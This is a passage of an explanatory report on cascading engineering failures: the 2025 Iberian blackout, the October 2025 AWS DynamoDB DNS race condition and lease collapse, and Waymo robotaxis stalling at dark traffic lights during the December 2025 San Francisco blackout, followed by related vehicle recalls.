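On 28 April 2025 a similar loop blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the two grids collapsed in less than 90 seconds and more than 50 million people lost electricity. In this case power stations, rather than customers, disconnected from the grid, but the voltage rose as it did in Virginia.

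Many generators hold the voltage down by absorbing what engineers call reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. When such a generator disconnects, the absorption stops and the voltage rises, which can bring other generators to the voltage at which they disconnect to protect themselves. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, gives the main steps:

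- 12:32:57: 355 MW disconnects in Granada
- 12:33:16: 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz
- 12:33:17: 928 MW disconnects across five provinces
- 12:33:19: the peninsula begins to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe
- 12:33:21: the last alternating-current links to France and Morocco open

The second loss was roughly 2.0 times the first, and the third was roughly 1.3 times the second. These ratios are consistent with a loop gain above 1, but they aren't clean measurements of it because the voltage was also rising for other reasons. The time between losses also shrank from 19 seconds to one.

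The trip thresholds left very little margin. The network has a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts, and Spain allowed it to reach 435 on occasion, while Portugal's upper limit was 420. Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, notes that generators could already switch off at 435 or 440. Because these thresholds were so close together, a voltage rise that disconnected one plant was likely to bring others close to disconnecting.

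Another simple rule made the voltage rise faster. Many of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A solar farm that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 units after cutting its output to 50 MW, so the voltage would go up even though the farm was still connected. A rule based on voltage would have made the farm absorb more as the voltage rose, as the generators near the Virginia data centres did.

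The remaining defences were too slow or addressed a different problem. Operators had to switch Spain's reactors manually. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, and they had no time to add the rest. Both countries' automatic defence plans disconnected customers, which is the standard response when generation is lost and frequency falls. ENTSO-E found that this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. It may have raised the voltage further, since removing demand tends to have that effect.

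The expert panel on the Iberian blackout identified ineffective voltage control as the key problem. Some commentators had blamed renewable energy, or too little inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators that slows changes in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* rejects both explanations, quoting the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. Renewable technology itself was not to blame, but the fixed-proportion rule that many renewable plants followed was still part of the cause.

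Spain is only partly a case of rules working as written. The panel found that many protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the system, and that some conventional generators had not controlled voltage as expected. The size of the initial losses explains little about the outcome. The three Spanish disconnections totalled about 2,000 MW, 8 per cent of the 25,638 MW of demand that Spain lost, according to Digital Substation. Dominion's zone had lost 22 per cent of its demand but recovered within minutes, with a much larger grid around it and equipment that brought the voltage back down. Restoring supply took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain.

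### Rules for staying connected

The usual remedy is a ride-through requirement, which obliges a facility to stay connected during disturbances up to a stated severity. Grid operators previously faced the same problem with wind and solar plants, whose electronics used to disconnect during minor faults. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019, and mandatory standards came later. Texas has acted fastest on data centres, and its ride-through rule took effect on 1 August 2026.

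National rules are further behind. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission grid, ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for what FERC calls computational loads. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) requires the first standards by 31 December and a plan for the next phase by 1 March 2027. The first phase covers connection requirements and the data planners need to model how a site trips and recovers. It does not include a minimum ride-through requirement, which PJM expects NERC to add in 2027.

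The first standards passed NERC's final ballot in October. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they would apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. Patel (2026) writes in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to federal regulators in November.

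Without waiting for NERC's next phase, PJM (2026) asked in its filing of 16 November for ride-through requirements from 16 January 2027 for computational loads of at least 50 MW. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would normally get a year. A year may be too short for some sites. Savalia writes that some need only new settings, but others need design changes that take several years, and some existing sites cannot ride through at all. PJM also says that its requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event. They probably would have if sites had complied, but it is hard to say by how much until the investigators establish why the sites disconnected.

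The 50 MW threshold, raised from 20 MW in an earlier NERC draft, might exclude some of the load lost in 2024, which averaged only 50 to 60 MW per substation. This depends on how regulators group neighbouring buildings into sites. A size threshold suits a risk from single large customers, but the risk in 2024 came from many medium-sized customers with the same settings.

If the ride-through requirement specifies only how deep and how long a single dip can be, a site could meet it and still leave the grid at the third dip, as most of the load did in 2024. To prevent this, the requirement also has to state how many successive dips a site must ride through, and over what period. For the Virginia lines, that would be at least six dips in 82 seconds.

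## The Amazon cloud failure of October 2025 and an out-of-date check

In October 2025, cloud services in northern Virginia failed for more than 14 hours. Two copies of one program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, had happened to update an address list in an order that left it empty. Engineers restored the list in under three hours, but by then other automatic systems had problems they could not recover from by themselves.

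### An address list with three writers

Programs refer to network services by name but connect to them by numerical address, which they look up in a directory called the Domain Name System (DNS). To use DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, a customer's program looks up the service's name and gets the address of one of several hundred load balancers, which pass requests on to the database servers. If the directory has no address under that name, the program cannot connect, even when the database is working.

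The right addresses change as Amazon adds capacity and as machines fail, so software keeps the directory up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the software's two parts. A Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically issues a plan listing the load balancers for each of DynamoDB's names and the share of traffic each balancer should get. Three Enactors, in separate groups of data centres, independently write the plan into the directory, so that updates continue if one fails.

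Each Enactor followed three rules:

- Before starting on a plan, check once that it is newer than the last plan applied.
- If another Enactor is in the way, keep retrying until the plan is in place for every name.
- Afterwards, delete plans much older than the one just applied.

Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gave more detail in a conference talk, and Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* contains a machine-made transcript of it. Before writing to a name, an Enactor has to take a lock, a record in the directory that shows which Enactor may write. If it cannot get the lock, it waits and tries again. The Enactors normally fail to get the lock about equally often, but on 19 October one failed several times in a row.

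### From a delayed Enactor to an empty list

In the trace below, A is the delayed Enactor and B is a faster one. The plan numbers come from Howard's illustration and are not the real ones.

1. A picks up plan 110, checks that it is newer than the active plan and starts writing it to DynamoDB's names.
2. A repeatedly fails to get a lock and falls behind.
3. The Planner issues 35 more plans.
4. B picks up plan 145, checks it and writes it to every name.
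5. B starts its clean-up, which covers all plans much older than 145.
6. A gets the lock for DynamoDB's main name in the region and writes plan 110 over plan 145.
7. B's clean-up deletes plan 110, and every address under the name disappears.
8. An Enactor tries to install a newer plan. The same operation has to save the active plan as a fallback, in case the new one turns out badly. The active plan no longer exists, so the operation fails, and so does every later attempt.

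The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. According to Howard, the outage would still have been very large without step 8 but would have ended quickly, because the next plan would have refilled the list.

Every step up to the deletion followed the rules. Plan 110 was newer than the active plan when A checked it, A kept retrying as it should, and plan 110 was much older than B's. But the check protected the list only if the active plan did not change between the check and the write. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first.

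The lock did not help, even though it was better designed than the check. Each write began by deleting the lock record, and the directory rejected the whole write if the record was not exactly as the Enactor expected. At step 6, A therefore confirmed at the moment of writing that it was allowed to write, but the operation did not check whether A's plan was still the newest.

The clean-up rule also depended on how fast the Planner worked, because it measured age in plans rather than minutes. If it deleted anything 30 plans behind, for example, an Enactor's plan would be at risk after a five-hour delay when new plans came every ten minutes, but after only five minutes when they came every ten seconds. AWS has not published the real interval, but Howard said that most new plans came from routine changes in capacity and traffic, which could have waited. He thought the race would never have come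 to light if there had been fewer plans.

Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that interacted in the failure: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing operations and the fallback record. Amazon had added each of them to make the system more reliable. This is good evidence for Perrow's argument that safeguards can create new kinds of accident, though Amazon would not necessarily have been better off with a single Enactor and no fallback.

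### Two changes that break the sequence

If A had compared the plans again as it wrote, it would have found plan 145 at step 6 and dropped plan 110. If the clean-up had skipped the active plan, plan 110 would have stayed in force, with somewhat outdated addresses, until an Enactor replaced it. Howard said the team had designed the system to tolerate a brief return to an older plan.

Either change would have prevented the outage, but only if the check and the action it protects form one indivisible operation. Otherwise B could confirm that plan 110 is inactive, A could then activate it, and B could delete it, which would repeat the original fault in a different place. The lock already relied on the directory's support for indivisible operations, so handling a record of the active plan's number in the same way would probably have been enough to stop A at step 6.

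### Trying every order of steps

Ordinary tests are bad at finding race conditions. Howard said that a test might run a million times without producing the order of events that causes the failure, and that if it failed once, an engineer might rerun it, see it pass and blame the test equipment.

A model checker searches systematically for the order of events that causes a failure, so finding it doesn't depend on chance. An engineer describes the system as a set of states and the steps that lead from one to another. Here a state would record which plan is active, which plans still exist and how far each Enactor has got. The engineer also writes down an invariant, a statement that must always be true, such as "the active plan exists". The checker then works out every state the system can reach in one step, then in two, and so on, and tests the invariant in each. When it searches this way, no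 other violation can be reached in fewer steps than the first one it finds.

A version small enough to check by hand has five steps. A checks plan 110 and writes it, while B checks plan 145, writes it and cleans up. An Enactor drops its plan if the check fails or if the plan no longer exists. Each Enactor's own steps stay in order, but the two sets can mix in ten ways:

| When A checks | When A writes | Orders | Result |
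|---|---|---|---|
| Before B writes | Before B writes | 3 | Plan 145 replaces plan 110 |
| Before B writes | Between B's write and B's clean-up | 2 | **B deletes the active plan** |
| Before B writes | After B's clean-up | 2 | Plan 110 no longer exists, so A drops it |
| After B writes | Never | 3 | The check fails, so A drops plan 110 |

Two of the ten orders empty the list. If A compares its plan with the active plan again as part of the write, it drops plan 110 in both of those orders, and none of the ten breaks the invariant. In real operation, those two orders occur much less than two times in ten, because A has to fall many plans behind and then write during B's clean-up.

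Two engineers published larger reconstructions within weeks of the outage. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) used a tool called Spin to model one Planner and two Enactors. The search stored 23,201 states and found a violation. The faster Enactor applies plan 4 and begins its clean-up, deleting plans 1 and 2 but leaving plan 3 as too recent. The slower Enactor then activates plan 3, and the faster one resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3. Spin normally follows one sequence of steps as far as it can before trying another, so this may not be the shortest violation. Younas removed the fault by making the critical steps indivisible.

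*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) builds on Younas's model and uses TLA+, a language for describing systems that a model checker can search. A first version treated all of an Enactor's work on a plan as one indivisible step and contained no race. When the modeller split the work into receiving, applying and cleaning up, the checker found an order of steps that deleted the active plan. Simplifying a model too much can therefore remove the fault before the search begins. The post describes no check for newer plans, whereas Younas included one at the start, yet the order of steps that deletes the plan is nearly the same in both. The check gave very little protection when a long delay followed it.

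Neither reconstruction includes the fallback record, which Howard described only later, so both explain why the list became empty but not why the Enactors could not refill it.

Amazon had formal models of other parts of DynamoDB but none of this one. Its engineers built one in TLA+ after the outage, and it showed that the original design was correct. Small later changes to the code had introduced the fault, so model checking the original design would not have found it. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system meets a requirement for all inputs the model allows, and its usual weakness is that engineers have to keep the model in line with the program. Howard said that they used Amazon's AI assistant to compare the two, and that it found some differences that mattered and others that were deliberate simplifications. Model checking, which searches every state, also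 suits software with a limited number of distinct states better than systems in continuous motion, such as aircraft, which need other kinds of proof.

### Leases that expired while they waited

Repairing the list took until 2:25 a.m., partly because many of the team's repair tools relied on the Enactors. DynamoDB then worked again, but another Amazon service, EC2, did not.

EC2 rents out virtual computers on Amazon's physical servers. A manager program holds a temporary claim, called a lease, on each server and renews it every few minutes by checking the server's state. EC2 does not start new virtual computers on a server without a valid lease. The checks failed without DynamoDB, so leases gradually ran out during the night, but virtual computers that had already started kept running.

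When DynamoDB returned, the managers tried to restore the leases. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS describes the result as "congestive collapse".

AWS has not published the numbers, but a small invented example shows the mechanism. A manager handles 10 lease requests a second, in order of arrival, and looks after 1,500 servers. Each server needs a renewal every five minutes, which makes 5 requests a second, or half of what the manager can handle. An attempt that has waited for 60 seconds times out and joins the back of the queue as a new request, but the manager still has to work through the old one. After an outage, all 1,500 leases have run out and all the requests arrive together:

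| Minute | New requests | Queue at start of minute | Requests handled | Leases restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 900 | 1,800 | 600 | 0 |
| 3 | 900 | 2,100 | 600 | 0 |
| 4 | 900 | 2,400 | 600 | 0 |

From the second minute on, the manager processes only requests that have already timed out. The 600 restored leases soon come up for renewal, and those requests time out in the queue too. The same manager would have restored all the leases in under three minutes if only 1,000 had expired, but at around 1,200 the backlog becomes permanent.

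Emptying the queue would not be enough, because the servers without leases would all request them again at the same time. Admitting 10 requests a second would restore all 1,500 leases in two and a half minutes. After several other attempts, Amazon's engineers did something similar at 4:14 a.m., limiting incoming work and beginning to restart some of the managers to clear their queues. By 5:28, every server had a lease.

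### Failures that outlast their cause

Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which a temporary disturbance pushes a system into a bad state that then sustains itself. Brooker (2021) describes such a system as "Up, but down", because it is busy producing results that nobody is waiting for any more. He quotes Bronson and colleagues, who introduced the idea, as observing that these failures can happen without broken hardware, wrong settings or software bugs, and that the cause is often a feature meant to improve efficiency or reliability.

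Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, went through hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attributed at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade to such failures. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and engineers had to reduce the load directly in more than half. The reports often lacked detail, so some classifications are judgement calls. The study also cannot show how common metastable failures are overall, because companies mostly publish reports on their worst outages.

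The maximum length of a queue can decide whether a system recovers. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients give up after 5 seconds and retry up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but was still stuck half an hour later when the queue had room for 150.

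The server takes 15 seconds to clear a full queue of 150, so every client gives up before its request reaches the front. Five new requests a second, each sent up to six times, can become 30 a second, three times what the server can handle. The server clears a full queue of 35 in only 3.5 seconds, so every request that gets into the queue receives an answer in time. The designer of the longer queue presumably wanted to turn fewer customers away.

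A busier server has less spare capacity to recover from a surge. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar server with a normal load of 9.5 requests a second that stayed stuck for at least ten minutes after a surge. Reducing the load to 8 requests a second let it recover quickly. A test at normal load would show nothing wrong with either server. To find the problem, a tester has to overload the system, remove the overload and see whether performance returns. Queues for human help can behave the same way if people give up and ask again.

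Several AWS researchers helped write the two papers, and the first appeared five months before the outage. Yet AWS acknowledges that it had no established procedure for recovering the lease managers. It had tested the system at large scale, but apparently had not tested restoring nearly all leases at once.

### Health checks that removed working machines

The backlog then reached the system that sends network settings to new virtual computers. From 6:21 a.m. the settings arrived late, so EC2 could start a machine that nobody could reach.

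Amazon's load-balancing service runs regular health checks on its machines and removes any that fail from the directory. That morning it put new machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived. Some failed a check, passed the next and failed again, although nothing was wrong with them. Repeatedly removing machines and putting them back slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered another automatic response, which moved traffic away from entire groups of data centres. Some customers' remaining machines could not carry the load, and connections failed. Engineers noticed at 6:52 a.m. and turned off the automatic removal of capacity at 9:36, which ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

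The rule treats a failed check as evidence that the machine is faulty. That is probably right when one machine in a hundred fails the check. But if forty fail within a few minutes, the fault is more likely in the network or the checking system, and removing the forty machines makes things worse.

A similar failure occurred on a large gaming platform without a network fault. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it using the company's internal report. A manager program checked for regular signals from the active servers. When a server stopped sending them, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. Putting a server to sleep was almost instant, but waking one took much longer. After several servers crashed, the rest became overloaded and failed to send their signals, so the manager put them to sleep before their replacements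 were ready. The replacements then became overloaded too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the manager to delay each removal by more than the time a replacement needs to start plus the time the manager waits for a missing signal. If these are 60 and 10 seconds, the delay is more than 70 seconds. They proved that this version always returns to the required number of servers if crashes eventually stop and servers send signals again as soon as enough of them are active. It is unclear whether a delay would have helped Amazon, because AWS has not said how late the network settings were.

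### A limit on how much a health check can remove

AWS promised a different remedy for its load balancers, a "velocity control mechanism" that limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks make it move traffic elsewhere. This seems the right kind of limit because it works even if no one knows why the checks are failing.

The limit is a disadvantage when the machines really are broken. Suppose a service needs 60 per cent of its machines to carry its traffic, and half of them fail their checks.

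- If the failures are false and the service removes all of those machines, the remaining 50 per cent receive a fifth more traffic than they can carry.
- If they are false and a limit stops removal at one third, the remaining 67 per cent can cope.
- If they are real and the same limit applies, a quarter of the machines still in service are dead, and roughly a quarter of new connections fail until a person steps in.

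The trade-off is usually worthwhile, because half of a large group of machines seldom fails at once, and when it does, the working half could not carry all the traffic anyway. But the word "velocity" does not make clear whether AWS limits the total capacity removed or only the rate of removal. A limit of 10 per cent every ten minutes would still let a faulty checker remove everything in 100 minutes, much as the 737 MAX's limit on each trim movement did not limit the total movement. On 20 October, engineers took 164 minutes from noticing the problem to stopping the removals. The limit also applies to each load balancer separately, so many of them could still remove capacity at the same time if they all relied on the same faulty checks.

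For EC2, AWS said it would test the recovery of leases and limit incoming work to the network-settings system based on the length of its queue. Both changes address what went wrong. A limit based on queue length should take effect before requests start to expire, whereas during the outage engineers had to impose a limit by hand, nearly two hours after DynamoDB recovered.

The later fixes to the DNS software are much better documented than the other changes. Amazon switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide on the morning of the outage, which left the existing addresses in place. This was a safe default because a slightly old address list still works and DynamoDB adds capacity well ahead of need. According to Howard, engineers had fixed the race and validated the fix by 22 October, installed it in one region by 24 October and everywhere by 28 October. Amazon is also dividing DynamoDB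 into isolated units, each with its own DNS management, so that one bad update cannot empty the list for a whole region. That work began before the outage and depends on customers updating their software. AWS does not appear to have published anything further about the load-balancer limit or the changes to EC2.

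## Robotaxis that stopped to ask for help in the San Francisco blackout

Machines that wait for people can build up a backlog similar to that of Amazon's lease requests, which were waiting for a program. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped at some of the dark junctions and waited for remote staff to confirm that they could cross, but the staff had fallen behind.

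### A cautious rule for dark traffic lights

Much of the software in a driverless car is learned. Training on large amounts of data produces the parts that pick out pedestrians and traffic lights, and often the parts that predict where other road users will go. But people decided what a Waymo car should do when it is unsure, and the trouble in the blackout came mainly from that policy. Waymo (2026) described it in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service:

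- Treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns to cross.
- In some cases, ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go.
- Wait for the answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the days after the blackout, describes the confirmation rule as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked in smaller outages. The rule was sensible for a small fleet, because a car that crosses at the wrong moment could hit someone, while waiting for a prompt answer causes only a short delay. But the rule relied on prompt answers, and how quickly a car gets one depends on how many other cars are requesting confirmation at the same time.

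### From noon to eleven

Waymo detected the first dark signals at about noon, and for several hours its cars handled them without notable trouble. At around 3 p.m. it began bringing some cars back to the depot because its own facilities had also lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, and answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions in already disorderly traffic. One resident told Fortune that five were crowding the junction outside his apartment and his Uber driver had to swerve through them to reach him. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or call them back.

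The filing does not explain why the surge came five hours after the first lights failed. The sun set a few minutes before five, so darkness may have made the junctions harder to judge, or the cars may have been reaching more failed lights by then.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the Commission's definition of a stoppage, meaning that the car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were fewer than 64, and some of those cars were parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand.

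Waymo cautions that dark signals did not cause all 1,593 stops. The total also includes cars caught in congestion, at crowded merges or behind other stationary vehicles. This is a fair point, but the filing doesn't give the number of stops on an ordinary Saturday, which would help to show how much it matters. Waymo claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports to the Commission.

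The 96 per cent figure shows that few cars needed retrieving, but not how long the stops lasted. A car that blocked a junction for twenty minutes and then drove on would count as a success. The Commission had asked for the durations, but Waymo did not give any. However, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

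### How the wait grows

Waymo's filing does not give the number of remote workers on duty or the time they took to answer, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 300 cars are in the blackout area, and each sends a request after every five minutes of driving. The staff can answer 30 requests a minute, in order of arrival. While all the cars are moving, they send 60 requests a minute, twice what the staff can handle.

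| Minutes since the lights failed | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car to ask | New requests per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 60 |
| 2 | 49 | 1.6 minutes | 50 |
| 5 | 95 | 3.2 minutes | 41 |
| 10 | 130 | 4.3 minutes | 34 |
| 20 | 147 | 4.9 minutes | 31 |
| Eventually | 150 | 5 minutes | 30 |

The queue stops growing because a waiting car sends no new requests. With N cars, T minutes of driving between requests and c answers a minute, it levels off when the moving cars send requests exactly as fast as the staff answer them:

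(N − waiting cars) ÷ T = c

The number of waiting cars is therefore N − cT, and each car waits N ÷ c − T minutes. The loop stabilises with half the fleet stopped in the road.

The formula also shows why smaller outages would have given little warning. If each car met fewer dark lights and asked for help only every 15 minutes, the fleet would send 20 requests a minute and the staff would keep up. Once the staff are overloaded, doubling the fleet to 600 cars without adding staff triples the wait, from 5 minutes to 15. Waymo comes close to acknowledging this in its blog post, which says the company is refining the confirmation rule to match its current scale.

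The example doesn't account for cars blocking one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others. A car that has received its answer may be stuck behind one that is still waiting, and may have to ask again once it can move. If a third of the answers were wasted this way, the staff would release only 20 cars a minute, and the wait would double to ten minutes. Smith wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause "spiraling delays" beyond those that a shortage of staff would explain. He labelled this as speculation, and nothing Waymo has published confirms it. If he is right, answering the car that blocks the most others first might work better than answering requests in order of arrival.

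To find the problem in advance, Waymo needed to simulate a blackout across a whole district, with the fleet at its evening size and only the staff who would be on duty. A test of one car at one dark junction, with a remote worker ready to answer, would have missed it. Comparing even a rough estimate of N ÷ T with c might have been enough to reveal it.

### An operational failure, and a gap in the rule

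Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University and an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said it did not look like a failure of the cars' software, and thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as cars had trouble. Waymo's later explanation of the backlog supports his view.

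In its filing, Waymo describes the blackout as a novel challenge, stresses that the city was advising residents to stay at home, and argues that the event raises no safety or reliability issue for the Commission's new rules. The two accounts give the same mechanism but differ over whether Waymo should have been ready for it.

Koopman's argument seems stronger. Smith and another legal scholar, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed remote assistants, and in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended contingency planning for automated transport. Although this particular blackout was hard to predict, it is not surprising that cars in one city would all need help at once.

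Suspending the service earlier would have had a limited effect, because cars without passengers still have to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or parking space. If Waymo had stopped taking bookings at 5 p.m., it would have avoided at most 55 minutes of new trips, though the queue was building up during that time.

Koopman is perhaps too generous to the software. Waymo says a car waits until somebody answers. The rule apparently had no next step, such as pulling over to the kerb if the way is clear, for a request that goes unanswered for two minutes. Better staffing would make such waits rarer, but a rule without that step still fails whenever the staff can't be reached. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Smith points out that the cars could not have received any help if the blackout had taken down all wireless communication.

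### Fewer questions and earlier warnings

Waymo made two main changes. It now gets an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so they send fewer requests.

Marking the region is the more useful change because it reduces the number of requests. In the invented example, cars that asked half as often would send 30 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff could answer. But a person or a system has to draw the boundary correctly, and power often returns street by street. The cars also lose some of the protection that the confirmations gave. The size of that loss depends on how often the remote workers answered no, which Waymo has not disclosed. If they almost never did, most of the requests were unnecessary.

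Both changes are specific to dark traffic lights, but a flood, a wildfire or a mobile network failure could make hundreds of cars ask for help too. An alert also leaves a manager to decide when to act, whereas a fixed limit could stop new trips automatically once the average wait passed, say, one minute. Waymo's filing does not describe such a limit.

### When stopping is unsafe, and when moving is

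Stopping is the usual safe default for a driverless car. SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the state the car should reach a "minimal risk condition". *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) argues that this idea assumes the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Its examples include about ten robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, several that pulled over during a storm in Austin and partly blocked traffic, and one that reportedly obstructed an ambulance crew after a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026.

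The examples come from news reports and official complaints, which rarely record the collisions that stopping prevents. They are good evidence that stopping causes problems for other people, but we can't reliably judge from them how often a different response would be better.

Smith wants the standard to set minimum requirements for what counts as a minimal risk condition. A level 4 car has to reach one without human help, while a level 3 car needs a person ready to take over. Smith says level 3 is arguably the more accurate label for a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. That label would matter to Waymo, whose business depends on having nobody in the driver's seat.

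A rule that a car in doubt should always get out of the lane can also cause harm, as a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as an impact on the side of the car. The rule for such an impact was to pull over out of traffic, so the car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before making its final stop.

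Tandon and colleagues list a pedestrian dragged under a car among their stopping incidents, but in the Cruise case the further injuries happened when the car moved again after stopping. Pulling over is a reasonable response to a scraped door, but a car should stay put when someone may be under it. The software had misidentified the collision, and the rule gave the right response for the collision it had identified.

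Cruise recalled its 950 cars the following month and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. Its engineers could have looked for the fault by simulating each kind of impact, running the responses meant for the other kinds, and checking which misclassifications could injure somebody. They would have quickly seen that pulling over after hitting a pedestrian was dangerous. When a misclassification could injure somebody, the car should stay still until a person has checked, and remote staff should answer that car before any waiting at a traffic light.

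### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Driverless taxis rarely have to go to a garage for a recall, because the company owns the cars and can update them remotely. Waymo's recalls over the following year mostly concerned what its cars recognised and how they ranked dangers. The first came ten days before the blackout.

| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Stopped for a bus, then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out | about 3,000 | Possibly priorities |
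| Flooded roads, spring 2026 | Detected deep water, slowed down and kept going | 3,791 | Priorities |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | Drove past closure signs or between cones into work zones | 3,871 | Recognition, priorities or both |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Entered closed lanes and continued along them | 4,488 | Not yet clear |
| Police directions, November 2026 | Stopped for an officer, lost sight of the officer and moved off | 4,488 | Keeping to an instruction |

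#### Flooded roads

On 20 April, during storms in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, records that the car detected water that might be too deep and continued at reduced speed. The car therefore recognised the hazard well enough, but its response was too weak, since slowing down does not make deep water passable.

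The filing gives no reason for the design. Stopping suddenly on a fast road can cause a collision from behind, so the designers may have reserved it for obstacles they considered more dangerous than water.

The same day, Waymo applied an interim remedy of weather controls and map changes that keep cars away from faster roads when flooding is likely. This relies on someone predicting where the water will be rather than on a car judging its depth. The restrictions had evidently not solved the whole problem by May, when the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

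#### Freeway construction and the California ban

In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. If priorities were to blame, a car might have detected the cones and still driven between them to avoid a hazard it had ranked as worse.

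In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade describes merging lanes, construction signs, flashing lights and the car speeding up. Police chased the car until it left the freeway.

Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make this mistake in one day unless the signs were very poor. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, but Waymo's cars run the same software, just as many of the Virginia data centres had the same counter. Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction repairs the whole fleet. Waymo could also close a stretch of road to all its cars as soon as one had entered a work zone there. The filing does not give the times of the seven events, so it is unclear how many of them this rule would have prevented.

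The June remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher among hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo took all its cars off freeways in May, began to return them on 25 June and had updated the whole fleet by 29 June. The remedy also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. That is probably wise, since a freeway is a bad place to stop and wait, but it gives another task to the staff who fell behind in December.

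*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 incidents in closed lanes after the remedy, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury. Waymo's June filing describes 13 earlier incidents, in two groups. The remedy did not eliminate the risk, and we can't tell whether it reduced it without knowing the number of freeway miles driven in each period.

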